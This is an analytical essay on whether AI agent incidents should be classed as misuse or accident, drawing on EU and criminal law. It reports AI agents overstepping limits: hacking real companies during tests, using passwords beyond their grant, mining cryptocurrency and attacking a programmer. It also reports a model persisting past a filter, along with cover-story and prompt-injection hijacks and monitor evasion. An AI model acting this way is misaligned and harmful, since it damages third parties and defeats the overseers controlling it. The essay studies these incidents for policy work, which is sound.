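The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would make intention more important. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. On 4 December, the proposal was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

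Such a rule would cover the test incidents, but whether it also covers misuse depends on whose intention counts. If an action is unintended whenever the developer did not want it, the rule would cover GTG-1002's break-ins, and a developer could be liable for a spy's use of its model. If the user must not have wanted it either, the rule would leave out most misuse. OpenAI's models acted against Hugging Face without their developer wanting it, so that case is the clearest example on either reading. The Monterrey case would again be hard to place.

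Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed that agents under test had hacked outside systems. In October, The Next Web had reported that the Commission was asking the companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the EU's AI Act did not cover such tests because of an exemption for research.

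The act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. This exemption favours the companies where the model was unreleased, as with the early version of Opus 4.6 and one of the models in the Hugging Face case. It helps them less where customers were already using the model.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Anthropic's agents reached real systems, but the act's definition of such testing describes a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and Anthropic thought it was running a simulation. The Commission could also point out that developers of the most capable general-purpose models must manage systemic risks arising from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. If the exemption covered every test before release, that duty would have little effect at the stage when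 these incidents happened.

The exemption would not help a developer in a case like GTG-1002, because the attackers used a product that was already on sale. But Gardhouse and colleagues find that relatively little of the AI Act addresses malicious misuse of agents. Most of the detailed expectations are in a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which calls for extensive measures to prevent misuse.

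## Whether misuse and accident stay distinct when the model acts

Registers and laws classify these cases differently, partly because people disagree about what makes an event misuse. Some think it depends only on the intent of the person behind the agent. Others look at the model, because an agent can't do harm unless its model complies with the plan. Two other options are to record the person's intent and the model's conduct as separate facts, or to deny that misuse and accident are mutually exclusive.

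### The person behind the agent

Criminal law has long dealt with people who use an unwitting person to commit a crime. The Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, part of a guide to Australia's federal criminal code, recounts an English case from 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a vial of poison and told her it was medicine. The nurse did not use it, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the boy's act counted as the mother's own, and she was guilty of murder.

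*Innocent Agency and Causation* (Williams, 1992) explains that, under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who acts through an innocent party is the perpetrator. She cannot be an accessory, because the innocent party has committed no crime for her to assist. The innocent party can also be an adult using professional judgment. In a Virginia case described in a court opinion on FindLaw, Bailey set up a confrontation between the police and a man he had been arguing with. The police shot the man dead, and Virginia's Supreme Court held Bailey criminally responsible. The officers decided to fire, much as Claude decided which passwords to try.

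On this reasoning, GTG-1002's operators were the intruders because they wanted the break-ins and lied to Claude to get them. According to the Australian guide, prosecutors need not prove that the agent was innocent, only that the defendant intentionally brought about the conduct. That helps considerably here because it has been hard to establish what a model believed.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies the doctrine of innocent agency to AI agents that hire people online for small parts of a crime, such as renting a van. A hired person who knows nothing of the plan is an innocent agent, and responsibility passes to whoever coordinated it. Krook assesses the liability of the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired person in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. He finds clear guilt in only one, that of a user who deliberately orders the crime. He finds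 no liability in nine, but five of those concern the AI agent itself, which no court can convict at present.

Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, had already set out three models of liability for crimes involving AI. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, explains how each would work:

- **Perpetration via another.** The AI system has the legal position of a child or an animal, and the offender is the programmer or user who directed it.
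- **Natural probable consequence.** A programmer or user is liable for a crime they did not order if they knew it was a natural and probable result of the program or its use. Hallevy's example is a factory robot in Japan that identified a worker as a threat to its task and pushed him into a machine, killing him.
- **Direct liability.** The AI system is itself the offender. This is easiest to imagine for offences that require no guilty mind, such as speeding by a self-driving car.

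The first liability model fits both 2025 operations. Direct liability would undermine the idea that the AI model is only an instrument. Hallevy argued in *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* that all three liability models fit current definitions of criminal law. But in the preface to a later book, he wrote that perhaps the law should not yet hold technology criminally liable, and called such liability an "odd consequence" of those definitions. Krook rejects direct liability on practical grounds, because if a court somehow punished one session of an AI model, the user could open another and commit the same crime again.

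The Australian code requires the conduct of "another person", and software is not a person. But the model is then presumably a tool, and someone who commits a crime with a tool can be guilty without any special doctrine. Williams also thought that ordinary rules of causation could fill the doctrine's gaps.

A more serious objection is that an agent makes choices its operator did not. Capps, in a University of Chicago dissertation on accomplices, describes a limit that the legal scholar Sanford Kadish found in the common law. If a person's act leads to a crime only through someone else's voluntary action, the first person has not committed that crime. *Machines Without Principals*, an article on liability for autonomous machines, predicts that the first fully autonomous ones "will not be tools". Gless, Silverman and Weigend, writing about robots and criminal law, point out that neither the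 makers nor the users of a self-teaching machine can foresee everything it will do.

This objection is weak where the agent chose only how to achieve the attacker's goal. GTG-1002's operators wanted passwords, and it would be strange to excuse them because they did not know which ones Claude would find. The objection is stronger in the Monterrey case, where Claude chose a target that the attacker had apparently not considered. Krook argues that a user who intends one crime is generally responsible for a larger one of the same kind, provided the user foresaw it as possible. But he relies on a 1985 decision that the UK Supreme Court rejected in 2016. In English law, foresight is now only evidence that an accomplice intended to help with the further crime. An attacker could therefore be clearly guilty of the intrusion but have an arguable defence to whatever the agent added.

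The operator's intent is therefore enough to classify nearly all the known attacks as misuse, but it does not show whether the model behaved well or badly.

### The model that should have stopped

The opposing argument is that every misuse of an agent is also a failure of the model, so cases cannot be sorted by which of the two occurred. A coding agent cannot break into anything unless the model issues the commands, and a well-behaved model would have stopped at some point. A model that did not stop either accepted a false story it should have questioned or detected signs of a crime and continued.

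*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a large body of AI safety research that counts compliance with a harmful request as misalignment, on the grounds that an aligned agent would refuse. A classic example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that malicious users manipulated into posting racist messages, and that Microsoft shut down within 24 hours. Anthropic holds its models to a similar standard, writing in its September assessment of the test incidents that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail". Either an honest tester or a thief can cause those layers to fail, so the standard would apply to both accident and misuse.

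Chen and colleagues think this usage confuses two problems. They reserve "misalignment" for harmful behaviour by a working system in a benign situation. If the word also covered obeying a thief, readers could not tell from it whether the harm began with the person or the model. In one of their scenarios, an AI system called Lyra summarises patient records for an overwhelmed hospital and can upload files to an outside service. With more patients on the way, Lyra proposes sending the records to outside servers to process them faster, though nobody has suggested this. Chen and colleagues tested 21 models in scenarios of this kind and found that harmful choices were common.

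The claim that *every* misuse contains a model failure is also too strong. A criminal group could train its own model to obey criminals, and an attack by that model would be misuse even though the model did exactly what its developer and user wanted. Some deceived models may also have done nothing wrong. A sub-agent that GTG-1002 asked only to check whether a password opened a database might have had no more reason for suspicion than the nurse's son. In July, Anthropic wrote that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on how the model understands its situation.

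One reply is that a model can detect that a story is unconfirmed even when it cannot detect that the story is false. A bank clerk who transfers a customer's savings because of a convincing phone call has made a mistake, even though the caller lied. Similarly, a model could require evidence of the owner's consent before it enters a live system. Opus 4.7 almost never considered whether it had such consent.

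This reply is good where the model has enough context to recognize what it is entering and some way to check. The extortionist's agent had both by the time it wrote ransom notes. The reply is weaker for a sub-agent with one narrow task. Requiring proof from everyone would also turn away some of the honest testers that Anthropic wants to serve. Model failure is therefore common in these attacks, but it is not part of what makes them misuse.

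### Recording the person and the model separately

If a malicious order and a model failure can occur in the same event, an investigator can record both. Krook's tables come close to this, because they list each party's act and intent in separate columns. Krook describes the agent's act as "commits or coordinates a crime" both when a misaligned agent commits a crime its honest user never wanted and when a criminal user orders one. The user's intent is listed as "None" in the first table and "Yes" in the second.

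The cases in this field fill all four combinations, if one reads the evidence about GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 as most accounts suggest.

| | Model had little sign of harm | Model went on despite signs of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone meant harm** | A GTG-1002 sub-agent that checked a single password | GTG-2002's agent, when it wrote ransom notes |
| **Nobody meant harm** | An agent that uses a password on a server it has every reason to think is its user's | Opus 4.7's attack on a real company |

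Labelling the top row misuse and the bottom row accident is correct, but it leaves out the difference between the columns. Chen and colleagues' classification has the same problem. They record separately whether a situation was malicious and whether the system was working reliably, but then place each kind of case in just one of three categories: misuse, malfunction or misalignment. They also classify harmful behaviour that comes from training as misuse. This fits cases where a saboteur corrupts a model on purpose, but not one of their own examples, in which researchers trained a model on insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Such training can damage a model without anyone intending it to.

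The risk score of Guru and colleagues similarly counted the person's threat and the model's contribution separately. Morales (2025), in *When Machines Break The Law*, proposes a "two-dimensional model" of accountability for AI, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Kaiserman's theory of partial liability. Morales also wants the law to give AI legal personhood and hold it criminally liable. Separate scores do not require that, because an investigator can judge that a model behaved badly without thinking it deserves punishment. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes current AI systems as able to interpret goals, devise strategies and carry out plans without being conscious or culpable.

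The two scores are not independent, however, because an operator who lies to a model changes the evidence it has, and so changes what counts as good conduct. A model that logs in after a careful lie may have behaved reasonably, but the same login would be inexcusable if the operator had openly admitted a malicious purpose. The same is true of people. A burglar's uniform may decide whether a guard was careless to let him in, but a court can still consider the burglar's intent and the guard's care separately.

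Measurement is a harder problem. A ransom note is good evidence of what an operator wanted, but to judge the model, Anthropic had to re-run sessions with altered evidence. Outsiders usually cannot do this, so the second score would be blank for most attacks. Leaving it blank is still more accurate than using a single label that implies someone has checked.

The table also fails to separate careful testers from careless ones, because its rows divide people only by whether they meant harm.

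### Krueger's objection to the pair

The AI researcher David Krueger complained about that gap before any of these attacks, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He was writing about the risk that AI causes human extinction, which he expected to come from "irresponsible, reckless, negligent deployment". He argued that the word "accident" makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable and excuses the people who took it, and that "misuse" suggests someone wanted the disaster, when almost nobody does. He thought most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He later clarified that he mainly objected to using the two words as a dichotomy.

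Criminal law recognizes degrees of fault between deliberate misuse and blameless accident. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) compares several legal traditions and finds three broad grades of fault: intent, recklessness and negligence. Roughly, a reckless person knows about a serious risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person overlooks a risk that a careful person would have noticed. Whether anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic was negligent depends on what careful testers would have done in their place. The question clearly arises at OpenAI, because staff there had advised that a test could continue despite an alert before the Hugging Face intrusion. The intrusion was an accident in the sense that nobody wanted it, but that doesn't settle whether anyone was at fault.

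Several people who replied to Krueger thought that was fine. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, said people get blamed for accidents all the time, and cited the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, which assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper on misuse and misalignment, gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents and blame on Boeing. *Proposal*, a separate forum post, recommended "accident risk" as the standard name for the danger from unaligned AI.

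This part of the dispute is about connotations, and ordinary usage largely supports Krueger's critics. His point about intention matters more for agents. Byrnes had distinguished cases where an AI does what its designers specifically intended from cases where it does something they never wanted. Krueger answered that this distinction is less solid than it looks, because intentions are "perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications". For example, the criminals of GTG-50014 intended to rob somebody, but often had no particular company in mind until their software found the victims.

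Rob Bensinger, a third participant, suggested a way to decide mixed cases. If someone tries to do harm with an AI but cannot control it, he would call the result an accident, because what the person wanted then makes no difference to what happens. By that rule, GTG-1002's thefts were misuse, since the operators got much of what they had asked for. If the attacker at the Monterrey water utility had wanted only data and the agent had shut off the water, that might have been an accident. The rule is sensible at the extremes, but it doesn't settle cases where the operator would have been pleased by the result but never thought of it.

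Byrnes eventually agreed that extinction risk does not divide well into accident and misuse, though he still found the contrast between intended and unintended behaviour useful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had added structural risk as a third category in 2019, and Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their own categories overlap. So experts already saw problems with the division before coding agents made the overlap more common and harder to ignore.

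One commenter, zeshen, used the example of guns to argue for keeping the distinction even if the categories overlap. Better safety procedures can prevent an actor from firing a real gun they think is a prop, while a school shooting calls for different laws and better security. Krueger accepted that the distinction might help in "some very limited contexts", but thought AI was too unlike guns for the comparison to show much. The comparison can still be tried on the cases described here.

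### One login under five conditions

Suppose an agent finds a password for a supplier's database, logs in without the supplier's consent and copies its customer records. An agent could run these same commands in different circumstances.

- **Cover story.** A thief tells the agent that the supplier has hired him to test its security.
- **Open instruction.** The thief says that he wants to steal the records and sell them.
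- **Misconfigured test.** A tester asks the agent to break into a fictional supplier on an isolated network. The network is in fact online, and the agent reaches a real company.
- **Overreach.** An honest employee asks for a report on last month's invoices. The agent lacks permission to see some of them, finds the password in an old file and uses it.
- **Hijack.** An honest employee asks the agent to summarise some documents. An outsider has planted text in one of them that tells the agent to log in and send the records elsewhere.

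One can then imagine each case twice, first without the malicious person and then with a model that stops unless it has good evidence that the supplier consents.

| Condition | Would the login happen without the malicious person? | Would it happen with a model that stopped? | What the model would have to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | No | No, but the thief could try another way | Nobody has confirmed the thief's claim |
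| Open instruction | No | No, but the thief could try another way | The instruction itself |
| Misconfigured test | Yes, as there was no such person | No | The company is real |
| Overreach | Yes, as there was no such person | No | The password gives access the user was never granted |
| Hijack | No | No, but the outsider could try another way | The instruction did not come from the user |

Removing the malicious person prevents three of the five logins, and changing the model prevents all of them. That seems to favour the view that the model's failure is what matters, but the table treats each login separately and leaves out what the person does next. The employee who wanted an invoice report will not look for another way to steal from the supplier. A thief whose agent refuses still wants the records, and he can type the password himself or switch to another model. GTG-50020, which hijacked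 an AI company's sandbox, went on to try similar techniques on about thirty other companies.

This difference in what happens next is the best practical reason to distinguish misuse from accident. It is an imperfect guide, because a model can also be persistent, as Mythos 5 was when a filter blocked it in Anthropic's replay. During such a session, the developer faces something much like an adversary, even though no person wants the harm. But the developer can retrain the model once the session ends, whereas a thief can come back later with a new account.

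Krook gives real examples of overreach. An agent at the Chinese company Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency during training, though its task did not call for it. Another agent published an article attacking a programmer who had rejected code it had written.

The thief would be the easiest case for lawyers. If he uses the cover story, he acts through a deceived agent. If he gives the open instruction, the agent is not deceived, but under the Australian rule that makes no difference to his guilt. In the hijack, the outsider is the offender. The employee is in much the same position as defendants Kingston describes who blamed malicious software for crimes committed from their computers. One British teenager was charged with attacking a computer system. His lawyer argued that a hidden program had launched the attack and then erased itself, and the jury was not sure enough of his guilt to convict.

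A guilty operator could try the same defence and blame the agent. The session records would usually expose the lie because they contain the operator's instructions. If the records are missing, Krook notes, it is unclear whether the agent did what its user wanted or acted on its own. Misuse can then look like an accident.

In the misconfigured test and the overreach, nobody intended the crime. Hallevy's second model does not seem to cover these cases in the US, because Kingston explains that US law requires an accomplice to have known that some criminal scheme was under way, and the honest employee knew of none. Offences based on negligence might still apply. *Operational Agency* warns that when no one has a guilty mind, the blame may fall on whoever was most directly involved with the machine, however little control that person had.

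### Which remedies need an adversary

Bans and prosecutions work only if there is somebody to ban or prosecute. They can work against the thief, but in the misconfigured test the account belongs to the developer. For deliberate misuse, Krook proposes making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, which would require intent. He would also make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so that a court could hold them responsible without proof of intent. Strict liability could cover the employee whose agent overreached.

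Isolation and clear instructions about scope prevent accidents that involve no adversary. After its test incidents, Anthropic recommended checking every route to the internet before a test and watching the records while it runs. It thought Claude probably would not have gone online if the prompts had explained which systems were in scope. It has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards. These measures would not stop deliberate misuse, because an attacker wants the agent online and decides its scope.

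The investigations also differ. In July, Anthropic said it was following a "blameless postmortem culture" and would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Nobody would investigate GTG-1002 with that kind of review, which engineers use so that colleagues will describe their own errors openly.

Other remedies apply in all five conditions, because they act on the model or its commands. A model that refuses to rely on unverified authority would stop for both the thief with a cover story and the tester with a faulty network. Filters and monitors can block a suspicious login regardless of who caused it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) expected alignment training to help with both accidents and malicious users. It was already too hopeful about accidents, because it considered an agent with an innocent goal increasingly unlikely to carry out an openly harmful plan. The test incidents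 are only partial evidence against this, because the models had orders to hack something. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence, because their models often chose harmful actions in entirely benign scenarios. They also found that safety prompts and filters gave unstable or limited protection.

Chocron and colleagues designed their method to trace agents run by honest operators as well as criminals to an account. The company that hosts the model could warn a careless customer and suspend a malicious one. In the hijack, the search would first lead to the employee's account, and only then would the outsider's role matter.

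Their experiments also show that a shared remedy works less well against someone who is trying to defeat it. The canaries, or markers, in one set of tests were features of a web page's subject and style. At the setting they chose for hacking exercises, the log search found the right session every time when nobody interfered. It succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the operator's software rewrote each page without information about which kinds of marker might appear, and 84 per cent of the time when the software had the full list of possible markers.

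Anthropic's September results should be read with the same caution. Its new monitors, which can block an agent while it is working, reliably caught the behaviour in the test incidents, but the agents in those incidents were not trying to hide from a monitor.

Shared remedies therefore do not make misuse and accident the same thing. Filters and refusals are useful in all five conditions because each one ends in a command from the model. They do not remove the earlier causes, such as a thief who has not been caught or a test network that is still online, so it still matters whether an incident was misuse or an accident.

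The shared remedies weaken one argument for the distinction. Shah and colleagues separated misuse from misalignment because the two need different defences. That reason is now less persuasive for a team building a filter on an agent's commands, since the filter has to catch the same login in every condition. The team still has to test the filter with both honest users and openly criminal requests. Tests with only honest users would overstate how well it stops a thief who rewords his requests, and tests with only openly criminal requests would not show whether it catches an agent like Lyra, whose users asked for nothing wrong.
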